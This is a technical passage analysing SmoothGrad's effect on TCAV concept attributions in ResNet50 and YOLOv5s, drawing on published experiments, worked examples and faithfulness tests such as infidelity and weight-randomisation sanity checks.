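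The problem remains even if every activation belongs to only one image, because the strength of the noise at layer l can vary from one activation to another. Suppose the layer has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the logit depends only on a₂, through the same kink as before. Pixel noise reaches a₂ with a standard deviation of 0.1 when a₁ = 0 and 0.5 when a₁ = 1. At a₂ = 0.9, the average gradient is (0, +0.52) in the first case and (0, −0.26) in the second. The first component is always 0, so a function with these gradients could not depend on a₁. But its slope along a₂ would have to change with a₁, so no such function exists. The problem disappears if the layers below l are linear, because the noise at layer l is then Gaussian with the same spread for every image.

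For a single image, the smoothed attribution S̄ is still the rate at which the average logit of the noisy copies changes as all their activations move a tiny distance along v. But no single smoothed upper network has slopes equal to the attributions of all the images.

Image noise can also move the activations out of the region where the CAV was learned. A 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value moves the image a distance of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39, as far as brightening every pixel by a tenth of the range. This noise is ten times as large as the noise that Smilkov and colleagues used to show how gradients fluctuate between images that look the same, so SmoothGrad averages over differences that a person can easily see.

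The linear classifier behind v learned to separate clean striped pictures from clean random ones. If noisy pictures have quite different activations, a step along v may no longer mean "more striped" for them. An analyst can check this by measuring the classifier's accuracy on noisy versions of held-out concept pictures. The upper network may also behave unusually on those activations unless it was trained with noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that training on noisy images makes saliency maps smoother, and that this effect adds to SmoothGrad's, but such training produces a different network from the one the analyst set out to explain.

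Activation noise has its own drawbacks. Activations differ in scale from layer to layer, so each layer needs its own σ. Gaussian noise added just after a ReLU makes some activations negative, which a ReLU never outputs, and independent noise on every unit ignores the correlations in real activations. Image noise at least produces activations that some image could cause, and the same σ works for every layer.

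### How quickly the smoothed attribution can change

Smoothing limits how much the attribution can differ between two nearby images. Let S(t) be the vanilla attribution of an image t, and let M be the largest size it reaches anywhere. The smoothed attribution of x is a weighted average,

S̄(x) = ∫ S(t) p(t − x) dt

where p is the density of the noise, a bell curve centred on x. For a second image x′ at distance d from x, the bell curve moves but S(t) stays the same, so

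|S̄(x) − S̄(x′)| ≤ M ∫ |p(t − x) − p(t − x′)| dt ≤ √(2/π) · M · d/σ ≈ 0.8 · M · d/σ

The middle integral measures how little the two bell curves overlap. It is 0 when they coincide and approaches 2 when they are far apart. For a given distance, doubling σ halves the bound. The argument doesn't require S̄ to be the slope of a smoothed function, so it holds for image noise. It also holds for activation noise, with distances measured between activations.

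In the example with the kink, slopes range from −2 to +1. Adding a constant to every slope does not change the differences between them, so M can be half the range, or 1.5. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed slopes at two activations 0.2 apart can differ by at most 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.48. The actual gap was 0.476.

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) prove a bound of the same form for noise added to a network's weights. If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, the gradient of its smoothed version changes by at most L/σ per unit.

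The bound guarantees little for whole images. Two attributions can never differ by more than 2M, so the bound only adds information when d is less than about 2.5σ, or 0.25 when σ = 0.1. Changing each of the 150,528 values by 0.00065, about a sixth of one brightness step, is enough to reach that limit. The invisible noise in Smilkov and colleagues' plot moves an image about 3.9, some fifteen times the limit. The bound describes the worst case, in which the gradient changes along exactly the direction that separates the two images. If a network is insensitive to most directions in pixel space, the smoothed gradient will be far steadier than the bound guarantees. Muzellec and colleagues' stability scores for SmoothGrad suggest this, but they measure pixel gradients in particular networks.

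Ye and Farnia mainly studied whether a saliency map stays similar when a network is retrained. They trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures and compared their gradient maps on the same test images. SmoothGrad, with 15% noise and 100 copies of each image, doubled the overlap between the 500 strongest pixels of the two maps from 0.061 to 0.122, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. A measure of structural similarity rose from 0.163 to 0.227. The maps still had little in common after smoothing. For one pair of newer architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, the overlap improved but structural similarity stayed at 0.201.

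They also found that the smoothed map moves further from the vanilla map as σ increases, and they give an upper limit on that distance that is proportional to σ. The limit requires a gradient that changes gradually, so it cannot hold at a ReLU's kink. Close to a border between regions, even very faint noise can reverse an attribution. At a = 0.999 in the example, the vanilla slope is +1, but the smoothed slope is −0.49 for σ = 0.1 and −0.38 for σ = 0.01.

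### How many noisy copies are enough?

With a finite number of copies n, S̄ is an estimate. Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the attributions v·g_i across the copies, so using four times as many copies halves the error. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that SmoothGrad converges at this rate, with an error that also depends on the largest gradient norm. Layers with larger or more erratic gradients therefore need more copies for the same precision.

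The spread s is useful in itself. VarGrad, a related method that Sarpong and Commey describe alongside SmoothGrad, uses the variance of the gradient instead of its average to mark inputs where the gradient is unstable. In TCAV, s does the same for one concept and one image, and it can be computed from the copies already made for SmoothGrad.

Fifty copies may be too few to determine even the sign of the attribution. The next table shows the attribution at a = 0.9 in the example. Each copy contributes either +1 or −2, so the binomial distribution gives the probabilities.

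| Noise σ | True S̄ | Spread s | Standard error, n = 50 | Chance of the wrong sign | Copies needed for S̄ to be two standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.52 | 1.10 | 0.16 | 0.1% | 18 |
| 0.3 | −0.11 | 1.45 | 0.20 | 28% | about 715 |
| 0.5 | −0.26 | 1.48 | 0.21 | 10% | about 130 |

At σ = 0.3, two runs of SmoothGrad on the same image would give opposite signs roughly 40% of the time. Fixing the random seed would make the result repeatable, but no more accurate. For the average to be at least two standard errors from zero, n must be at least (2s/|S̄|)². An attribution half as large needs four times as many copies, and one very close to zero needs an impractical number. A vanilla attribution has no such sampling error, since the same image always produces the same gradient, so SmoothGrad adds a source of sign flips, though a smaller one than it removes.

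Each copy requires its own forward and backward pass. For 1,000 zebra pictures and n = 50, that makes 50,000 forward and 50,000 backward passes, compared with 1,000 of each for the vanilla gradient. A detector needs a separate backward pass for every object it finds in every copy.

TCAV can reuse this computation across CAVs and layers. The average gradient ḡ does not depend on v, so the analyst can compute it once and multiply it by each of the 500 CAVs from the significance test. A backward pass to a shallow layer also passes through the deeper ones, so one set of noisy copies is enough for every layer under study. With activation noise, the analyst runs the lower layers only once per image, but each layer under study needs its own set of passes through the layers above it.

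### Where the usual settings come from

Mikriukov and colleagues used 50 copies and 10% noise, as Smilkov and colleagues had recommended. The percentage is σ divided by the range of pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues had chosen these settings by eye, from saliency maps of an Inception v3 classifier. They compared noise levels on five pictures of gazelles and judged that 10% to 20% kept the map sharp without losing the structure of the image. Beyond 50 copies, they saw little further change. They acknowledged that evaluating such maps quantitatively was an unsolved problem and that the ideal noise level depends on the image.

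In 2025, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still used noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 copies, based partly on Smilkov and colleagues' advice and partly on visual inspection of its own maps. A map that has stopped changing visibly is weak evidence about a concept attribution, which adds up thousands of gradient entries from a hidden layer and may depend only on the sign of the sum. The errors in those entries could cancel or accumulate, depending on how they align with v.

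Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, describe SmoothGrad as a way of estimating the gradient of a mollified network, meaning one blurred by averaging with a bell-shaped weight function, the kernel. The estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average for any number of copies n, and it converges to the mollified network's exact gradient as n grows. That gradient depends on the kernel and its width σ, not on n, so going from 50 copies to 5,000 cannot correct a poor choice of σ. At a = 0.9 with σ = 0.5, the extra copies would only reduce the estimate's scatter around −0.26.

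SmoothGrad uses a Gaussian kernel by convention. Zhou and colleagues compared it with four others, including a rectangular kernel that weights everything within a fixed range equally. In a test of how well maps locate the object in an image, the Gaussian kernel scored 0.704, the rectangular kernel 0.693 and the vanilla gradient 0.641. The rectangular kernel did slightly better than the Gaussian in two other tests, and no kernel did best in every test.

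They also propose setting σ so that 90% or 95% of the noise falls between −r and r, where r is the distance from the average pixel value to the maximum. If values run from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, this gives a σ of 0.30 or 0.26, well above the range that Smilkov and colleagues preferred. The rule keeps most of the noise within a plausible range of pixel values, but it does not depend on the network, the layer or the concept. In the earlier example, the position of the kink caused the sign to change at σ = 0.23, and that threshold cannot be calculated from pixel values alone.

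In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024), the same group, Zhou, Wang and colleagues, examined noisy pixels that fall outside the valid range. They applied 20% noise to 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with 50 copies of each. Every picture had out-of-range values, which made up 12.62% of all pixels. The group regards these as a source of error that more copies cannot remove. However, they measure that error only as the probability of leaving the range, which does not show how much the out-of-range pixels change the gradient.

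Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives every pixel its own σ. At the recommended confidence level of 95%, σ is the distance from the pixel's value to the nearer end of the range, divided by 2.24:

| Pixel value | SmoothGrad, 10–20% noise | AdaptGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.10–0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 (light) | 0.10–0.20 | 0.045 |
| 1.0 (white) | 0.10–0.20 | 0 |

AdaptGrad thus adds almost no noise to pixels that are nearly black or nearly white. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", those pixels matter most, so the method may smooth least where the analyst most wants smoothing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, because the noise is symmetric, the nearer end of the pixel range determines its size in both directions, which may leave more of the original fluctuation in the gradient. They also describe the confidence level as an empirical choice.

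In the paper's tests on ResNet50, the map's sparseness score was 0.563 for the vanilla gradient, 0.554 for SmoothGrad and 0.566 for AdaptGrad. These differences are small, and sparseness describes the map as a picture. None of the paper's tests covers hidden layers or the sign of an attribution.

A simpler remedy is to keep each noisy copy within the valid range, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises. The easiest way is to clip the values, but clipped noise no longer averages to zero. White pixels can only get darker and black pixels can only get lighter, by an average of 0.08 when σ = 0.2. This reduces the average contrast between a zebra's black and white stripes from 1 in the original picture to 0.84 in the noisy copies.

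## How much did SmoothGrad change attributions in ResNet50 and YOLOv5?

Mikriukov and colleagues computed concept attributions with the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad in the trained image classifier ResNet50 and the trained object detector YOLOv5s. In every layer they tested, at least 90% of the attributions kept their sign. The sizes changed more, by up to 31% of the total in one layer.

### Zebras and people

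Of the six networks the group had examined, ResNet50 had the most stable CAVs among the classifiers and YOLOv5 had the most stable among the detectors, so the other four may behave differently.

| | ResNet50 | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| What the attributions explain | the class score of 500 zebra pictures | the class score of 712 boxes around people |
| Concepts | stripes, zigzags, dots | legs, head, torso |
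| Layers tested | 7 | 10 |
| Attributions per layer | 500 × 3 = 1,500 | 712 × 3 = 2,136 |
| SmoothGrad settings | 50 copies, 10% noise | 50 copies, 10% noise |

The images of stripes, zigzags and dots came from BRODEN, a labelled collection. For the body parts, the group used the ICE algorithm, which finds recurring patterns in a layer's activations and cuts out the image patches that produce them. They inspected 30 sets of patches, kept three, and pasted one to five patches at a time onto a random-noise background. All 30 sets came from around the middle of the ten tested layers, so the shallower layers may represent these concepts less well.

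Each CAV separates one concept from the other two, whereas Kim and colleagues separated a concept from random pictures. The "stripes" CAV therefore points towards stripes and away from zigzags and dots. A positive attribution means that a small step in that direction raises the zebra logit.

The group left out the shallowest layers, which mostly respond to colours and textures. The first ResNet50 layer they tested is the seventh of the 49 convolutions on the network's main path. One would expect the gradient to be least stable in the omitted layers, because it has travelled furthest by the time it reaches them.

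### Following one box through fifty noisy copies

For YOLOv5s, Mikriukov and colleagues started all 50 backward passes from the same neuron, the class neuron of the box detected in the unmodified picture. *What is YOLOv5* (2024) divides the network into a backbone that turns the image into feature maps at several scales, a neck that combines those maps, and a head that predicts the boxes. For a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, the head outputs 25,200 candidate boxes, each with a score for every class. Post-processing discards candidates that have low scores or overlap a higher-scoring one.

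The candidates always come in the same order, so a position in the list identifies the same neuron in every noisy copy. If the group had used the best box in each copy instead, that box might have been candidate 9,000 in one copy and its neighbour 9,001 in the next. The average would then have mixed the gradients of two outputs, and a change of neuron could have looked like an unstable gradient.

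The group also describes how to explain a person the detector missed. The analyst draws the box that should have been there and picks the raw candidate box that fits it best, measured by the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The explanation then starts from that candidate's class neuron.

YOLOv5 also gives each candidate box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. A low objectness score can remove a box too, but the experiment used gradients only from class neurons, so it does not measure how concepts affect objectness.

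### Two measures of the change

Sign agreement is the share of attributions that have the same sign under the vanilla and SmoothGrad gradients. The group calls it accuracy (Acc) because they treat the vanilla sign as the correct answer and the SmoothGrad sign as a classifier's prediction. Swapping the two would give the same share.

Concept Attribution Deviation (CAD) measures the change in size:

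CAD = Σ|S − S̄| / Σ|S|

S is the vanilla attribution and S̄ the SmoothGrad attribution. Suppose SmoothGrad had given these values for the five zebras in the first example:

| Image | Vanilla S | SmoothGrad S̄ | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| D | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| E | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The differences add up to 1.56 and the absolute vanilla attributions to 6.61, so CAD is 23.6%. B and E change sign, so sign agreement is 60%. Image A accounts for almost two thirds of CAD although its sign stays the same, while B's sign change adds less than one percentage point. CAD therefore depends mainly on the large attributions, while sign agreement depends mainly on the small ones.

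The group defines CAD for a single image but gives one value per layer, without saying how they combined the images. The method can change the result a great deal. For images A and E alone, averaging the individual ratios of 20% and 150% gives 85%, while dividing the summed differences by the summed attributions gives 1.30/5.20 = 25%.

### ResNet50: less change near the output

The next table gives the counts for 3D-CAVs. "− to +" means the attribution was negative with the vanilla gradient and positive with SmoothGrad.

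| Layer | Convolutions above it | Both + | Both − | − to + | + to − | Sign agreement | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 667 | 687 | 80 | 66 | 0.90 | 31.3% |
| 2 | 36 | 709 | 721 | 41 | 29 | 0.95 | 17.5% |
| 3 | 30 | 693 | 721 | 43 | 43 | 0.94 | 19.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 716 | 709 | 41 | 34 | 0.95 | 18.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 886 | 561 | 26 | 27 | 0.96 | 12.8% |
| 6 | 6 | 789 | 688 | 13 | 10 | 0.98 | 5.8% |
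| 7 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.7% |

With 1D-CAVs, the pattern is similar:

| Layer | Both + | Both − | − to + | + to − | Sign agreement | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 669 | 718 | 52 | 61 | 0.92 | 20.7% |
| 2 | 748 | 697 | 26 | 29 | 0.96 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 731 | 704 | 33 | 32 | 0.96 | 14.1% |
| 4 | 709 | 727 | 30 | 34 | 0.96 | 14.4% |
| 5 | 728 | 724 | 26 | 22 | 0.97 | 10.5% |
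| 6 | 677 | 791 | 19 | 13 | 0.98 | 6.0% |
| 7 | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.6% |

With 3D-CAVs, CAD nearly halves between layers 1 and 2, stays level through layer 4 and then falls again. The share of flips rises slightly from 4.7% in layer 2 to 5.7% in layer 3, but this is probably not meaningful because each figure has a standard error of at least half a percentage point. The drop from 9.7% in layer 1 to 4.7% in layer 2 is too large for sampling error to explain.

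### YOLOv5: a plateau, then a drop

For YOLOv5s, the counts and sign agreement below are for 3D-CAVs, and the last column adds CAD for 1D-CAVs.

| Layer | Both + | Both − | − to + | + to − | Sign agreement | CAD, 3D | CAD, 1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 959 | 1,025 | 75 | 77 | 0.93 | 27.2% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 1,010 | 1,012 | 58 | 56 | 0.95 | 29.6% | 27.4% |
| 3 | 985 | 1,002 | 74 | 75 | 0.93 | 28.5% | 26.4% |
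| 4 | 985 | 1,007 | 74 | 70 | 0.93 | 29.7% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 973 | 980 | 87 | 96 | 0.91 | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| 6 | 1,001 | 990 | 80 | 65 | 0.93 | 29.2% | 22.5% |
| 7 | 1,054 | 1,015 | 28 | 39 | 0.97 | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 1,032 | 1,057 | 22 | 25 | 0.98 | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| 9 | 1,039 | 1,047 | 29 | 21 | 0.98 | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 785 | 1,321 | 11 | 19 | 0.99 | 14.1% | 14.5% |

CAD for 3D-CAVs stays between 27% and 31% over the first six layers and peaks in layer 5, where 183 of 2,136 signs (8.6%) flip. It drops by almost half between layers 6 and 7, then rises slightly at the end.

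The network's connections may explain this shape. The first six layers are in the backbone and the last four are in the neck, so the drop occurs at the boundary between them. The backbone also sends some intermediate maps directly to the neck, including the outputs of the blocks that contain layers 2 and 4. The gradient can therefore reach those layers by a short path as well as a long one, so a layer's number is a poor guide to how far its gradient has travelled. This is an inference, as the group did not test what causes the plateau.

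YOLOv5s uses the smooth activation function SiLU instead of ReLUs, yet its CAD in the first six layers is close to that of ResNet50's first layer. This fits the earlier point that a continuous gradient can still change quickly. But the two networks also differ in their images, concepts and task, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the activation function.

Mikriukov and colleagues note that CAD rises as sign agreement falls. This is true across all ten layers of YOLOv5s, but it barely holds within the first six. Layer 1 has the lowest CAD of those six and the second-highest number of flips, while layer 2 has a higher CAD and the fewest flips.

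### Do 1D-CAVs help?

In most layers, CAD is lower with a 1D-CAV than with a 3D-CAV. The group reports that the difference is typically 2 to 3 percentage points and occurs in every ResNet50 layer, but layer 6 is an exception, with 6.0% for the 1D-CAV and 5.8% for the 3D-CAV. Layers 7 and 10 of YOLOv5s are also exceptions.

In their figures, the advantage of 1D-CAVs against gradient instability is smaller in deep layers, although they conclude that 1D-CAVs resist it particularly well there. In ResNet50, the advantage is 10.6 points in the shallowest layer and is gone by the last two. In YOLOv5s, it averages about 3 points over the first six layers and is close to zero over the last four.

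The group attributes the advantage to 1D-CAVs having fewer parameters, which makes them vary less between training runs. That seems an unlikely cause, because both attributions in each comparison use the same CAV, so

S − S̄ = v·(g − ḡ)

and only the gradient differs. A more direct explanation is that, with a 1D-CAV, opposite changes in a channel's slope at different positions cancel in the average.

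### How much of CAD is only a change of scale?

If SmoothGrad multiplied every attribution by 0.7, each difference would be 0.3 × |S| and CAD would be exactly 30%. No sign would flip, the TCAV score would stay the same, and the images would keep their order from most to least sensitive. A CAD of 31.3% therefore does not show that the attributions are unstable.

SmoothGrad is likely to shrink attributions somewhat, because averaging cancels gradients that point in different directions. If half the noisy copies have an attribution of +3 and half have −1, the average absolute value is 2 but the average attribution is +1.

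The flip counts allow a rough check. Suppose that the vanilla and SmoothGrad attributions in a layer are jointly normal, centred on zero and equally spread out. If f is the share of flips, their correlation is cos(πf), and

CAD = √(2 − 2cos(πf)) ≈ πf

Without a change of scale, CAD should thus be about three times the share of flips. For 3D-CAVs:

| Layer | Flips | CAD expected without a change of scale | Reported CAD |
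|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, layer 1 | 9.7% | 30.5% | 31.3% |
| ResNet50, layer 4 | 5.0% | 15.7% | 18.0% |
| YOLOv5s, layer 5 | 8.6% | 26.8% | 30.6% |
| YOLOv5s, layer 2 | 5.3% | 16.7% | 29.6% |
| YOLOv5s, layer 10 | 1.4% | 4.4% | 14.1% |

In ResNet50, CAD is close to what sign flips alone would produce, so there is no need to assume that attributions also shrank much. In YOLOv5s, CAD is often far higher than flips alone would produce, and the published figures fit two explanations. Attributions may have shrunk by about 26% in layer 2 and 13% in layer 10, or many attributions in those layers may be far enough from zero to change considerably in size without changing sign.

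### Flips that cancel

A TCAV score counts positive signs, so flips in opposite directions cancel. In ResNet50's first layer, 80 attributions went from negative to positive and 66 from positive to negative with 3D-CAVs. Together that is 146 of 1,500, or 9.7%. The share of positive attributions over all three concepts was

- (667 + 66)/1,500 = 48.9% with the vanilla gradient
- (667 + 80)/1,500 = 49.8% with SmoothGrad

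SmoothGrad flipped the sign of roughly one in ten attributions, but the share of positive attributions changed by less than one percentage point. In layer 3, 43 attributions flipped in each direction, so the share did not change.

A TCAV score covers a single concept, so it can change more than this pooled share does. If all 80 changes to positive were for dots and all 66 changes to negative were for stripes, the TCAV score for dots would rise by 80/500 = 0.16 and the score for stripes would fall by 66/500 = 0.13. The pooled share would still go from 48.9% to 49.8%. A shift of 0.16 could move a score from 0.58 to 0.42, across the neutral value of 0.5.

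The group does not report scores for individual concepts, but the flip counts put an upper bound on how much any score changed. Even if every flip in the more common direction belonged to one concept, its score would have changed by at most 0.16 in ResNet50's first layer, 0.09 in layers 2 to 4 and 0.03 in layer 6. For YOLOv5s, the largest bound is 96/712 = 0.13, in layer 5.

The way the group trained the CAVs also keeps the pooled share steady. Consider the simplest classifier, which subtracts mean activations. With m for a concept's mean activation and equal numbers of pictures, the three CAVs before rescaling are

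- stripes: m_stripes − (m_zigzags + m_dots)/2
- zigzags: m_zigzags − (m_stripes + m_dots)/2
- dots: m_dots − (m_stripes + m_zigzags)/2

These three vectors add up to zero, so their dot products with any gradient do too. Every picture therefore has at least one positive and one negative attribution, unless all three are zero. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change the signs. The pooled positive share must then lie between one third and two thirds for any network, and if a picture's only positive attribution turns negative, another must become positive. Other linear classifiers need not follow this rule exactly, but all the shares in the tables above lie in that range, from 33% to 61%. The near-constant pooled share is therefore weak evidence that SmoothGrad did not change the individual TCAV scores.

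### Why no sign flipped in the deepest ResNet50 layer

The group does not explain why layer 7 had zero flips, but the reason may be that only one layer of ReLUs lies between it and the final average pooling. Noise can therefore change the gradient only by switching some of those ReLUs on or off, which fits the small but nonzero CAD of 0.7%.

Enough of these switches could still reverse an attribution's sign, so the attributions must also have been far enough from zero. The counts suggest that they were. With both kinds of CAV, exactly 500 attributions are positive and 1,000 negative, as would happen if one concept, presumably stripes, were positive for all 500 zebras and the other two negative for all of them. The three TCAV scores would then be 1, 0 and 0, the same all-or-nothing scores as in Aslam and colleagues' linear case. Layer 7's attributions thus seem to be stable because the gradient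 hardly depends on the picture. If so, they also reveal little about how one zebra differs from another.

### What the comparison leaves open

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that gradient instability has a minimal negative effect on TCAV. They advise using SmoothGrad only in shallow layers of networks with large backbones, such as ResNet101 or ResNet152, because at their settings it requires more than 50 times as much computation as the vanilla gradient.

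Whether the effect is minimal depends on the analyst's question. The group works on automated driving, where an engineer may want to explain why a detector found or missed one particular person. Changes that cancel out over hundreds of boxes can still alter the explanation of a single case. In the first six layers of YOLOv5s, switching between the plain gradient and SmoothGrad would reverse the sign of between 5% and 9% of the individual attributions.

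The experiment also measures disagreement between two estimators, not instability itself. The group interprets sign agreement as the share of cases in which gradient instability has no impact, but an unstable attribution can agree with SmoothGrad by chance. Suppose an attribution is +1 for 60% of the invisible variations of a picture and −1 for the other 40%. Its smoothed value is +0.2, so a vanilla gradient taken at one of those variations has the same sign 60% of the time. A stable attribution can also disagree with SmoothGrad. In the earlier example with the kink, the vanilla attribution at a = 0.9 was the same for every activation nearby, but smoothing with σ = 0.5 reversed it.

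Telling these cases apart would require recomputing both attributions on slightly altered images and checking which changes less. The group reports no such test. The 50 noisy gradients behind each SmoothGrad attribution contain related information, but the published figures use only their average.

They also report only one noise level and no repeated noise draws. Some of the 146 flips in ResNet50's first layer may be sampling error, because a smoothed attribution close to zero can change sign from one set of 50 noisy copies to the next. A different σ could also give more or fewer flips, so it is unclear whether 10% is typical.

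There is also no control with random CAVs. If their attributions changed just as much under SmoothGrad, the changes would reflect the gradient in general rather than these concepts. The control would be most useful in shallow layers, where a higher share of attributions flipped sign but the CAVs also separated the concepts less well. A poorly aligned CAV tends to give attributions closer to zero, which flip more easily, so the gradient alone may not explain the higher share.

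The advice about larger networks is an extrapolation, since the group tested neither ResNet101 nor ResNet152. ResNet50's first tested layer has 42 convolutions above it, while the corresponding layer has 93 in ResNet101 and 144 in ResNet152. If the correlation between gradients falls with the square root of depth, as Balduzzi and colleagues derived for residual networks with batch normalisation, it would be about a third lower in ResNet101 than in ResNet50, and almost half lower in ResNet152. Their result is for untrained networks and pairs of unrelated images, so it supports the direction of the advice but not an estimate of how many signs would flip. The plateau in YOLOv5s is another reason to be cautious about predicting instability from depth alone. Mikriukov's online publication list, which runs to 2026, has no later title about gradient smoothing.

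## Is the smoothed attribution closer to what the network does?

The answer depends on the size of the change the analyst cares about. The vanilla gradient describes how the logit responds to very small changes, while SmoothGrad better describes its response to random changes about as large as the noise SmoothGrad adds. The best-known tests of SmoothGrad's faithfulness used pixel maps, and their results conflict.

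### Are small-scale changes in the gradient meaningful?

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) uses a function of two numbers, a and b, to defend averaging gradients. The function's gradient switches between (1, 0) and (0, 1) each time the difference between a and b passes a whole number. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests b has no effect. But raising b by 4 raises the output to 18. The gradient averaged over a large region is about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this rise of 2.

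For the same function, the vanilla gradient can also be more accurate than the averaged one. If b rises by only 0.05, the output stays at 16, as the vanilla gradient predicts, whereas the averaged gradient predicts a rise of 0.025.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that small-scale changes are part of the function and that SmoothGrad explains a smoother surrogate. For images, they argue, the fine detail in a gradient reflects how sharply the network's output changes. To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how rounded their ReLUs were, with ten random seeds for each dataset. Sharper ReLUs produced gradients with more fine detail on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette.

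They measure the loss from smoothing as an "explanation gap", the difference in average spatial frequency between the original network's explanation and the surrogate's. By this definition, any method that removes fine detail has a gap, even if its map better predicts what happens when the image changes. The experiment is good evidence that the detail comes from the network, but the gap does not measure how useful the detail is.

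### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues propose a measure that does test predictions. Let Φ be an explanation with one weight per input value, F the network's output, and I a random change that the analyst subtracts from the input x. The infidelity of Φ is

INFD(Φ, x) = E[ ( I·Φ − (F(x) − F(x − I)) )² ]

I·Φ is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and F(x) − F(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

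The analyst chooses the distribution of I, and this choice determines which explanation is best. Yeh and colleagues show that, for changes to one input value at a time, the best explanation approaches the vanilla gradient as the changes shrink to zero. Their general formula also covers Gaussian changes with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The best weights are then the least-squares slopes, which integration by parts turns into an average gradient:

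Φ* = E[ I · (F(x) − F(x − I)) ] / σ² = E[ ∇F(x − I) ]

This is SmoothGrad with an unlimited number of copies. For random changes of that size, no other set of weights has a lower average squared error.

The function h(a) = a − 3 · ReLU(a − 1) from the earlier example shows how much the scale matters. At a = 0.9, with σ = 0.5 for SmoothGrad, the infidelities are:

| Standard deviation of the random changes | Vanilla slope, +1 | Smoothed slope, −0.26 | Predicting no change, 0 |
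|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00013 | 0.0037 | 0.0023 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The vanilla slope is far more accurate for small changes. For large changes, the smoothed slope has half the error of the vanilla slope, but it is only slightly more accurate than predicting no change, because one slope cannot describe both sides of the kink.

Yeh and colleagues' other measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most r:

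SENS_MAX(Φ, x, r) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A constant explanation would score a perfect zero, so the measure is only useful alongside infidelity.

They applied SmoothGrad with 200 copies and uniform noise of up to 0.2 per pixel, set r to 0.1 per pixel, and averaged the results over 50 images. They rescaled the maps before computing either measure, so the overall size of a gradient did not matter.

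| Explanation and images | Max-sensitivity, vanilla | Max-sensitivity, SmoothGrad | Infidelity, vanilla | Infidelity, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MNIST digits | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Gradient × image, MNIST digits | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| Gradient × image, CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| Gradient × image, ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that modest smoothing improves both measures. The improvement is clear for MNIST, but max-sensitivity did not change on CIFAR-10, and infidelity barely improved on ImageNet. Their tests also changed the images much more than the smoothing noise did. In the first row, they replaced the whole digit with a noisy blank image, and in the others they removed random squares.

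As the noise radius increased from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. More smoothing can therefore make an explanation more stable but less faithful.

Lower infidelity did not necessarily help people either. Sixteen participants looked at explanations of two networks that classified captioned pictures of birds and frogs. One network relied on the picture and the other on the caption. SmoothGrad reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants correctly identified whether a network used the picture or the caption only 50% of the time, compared with 47% for the vanilla gradient and 50% for guessing. With a map designed to minimise infidelity, they were right 88% of the time.

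### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. It used several measures, including rank correlation with and without absolute values, to compare the maps from before and after the replacement. In a separate test, it trained a new network on shuffled labels until the network had memorised more than 95% of them.

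The gradient changed substantially in both tests. SmoothGrad also changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that it passes the weight test too, although its map then resembles the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, hardly changed when the weights were changed.

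Yeh and colleagues repeated the weight test on a ResNet50 in which they randomised only the final layer. A lower correlation between the old and new maps is better:

| | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| With signs | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Absolute values | 0.57 | 0.62 |

This is mildly reassuring for concept attributions, which use the signs. But the vanilla gradient also passes, so the test gives little reason to prefer either one.

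The test also has problems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the data and the task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth, in which case a map could change partly because its gradient has become noisier.

### Removing pixels and retraining

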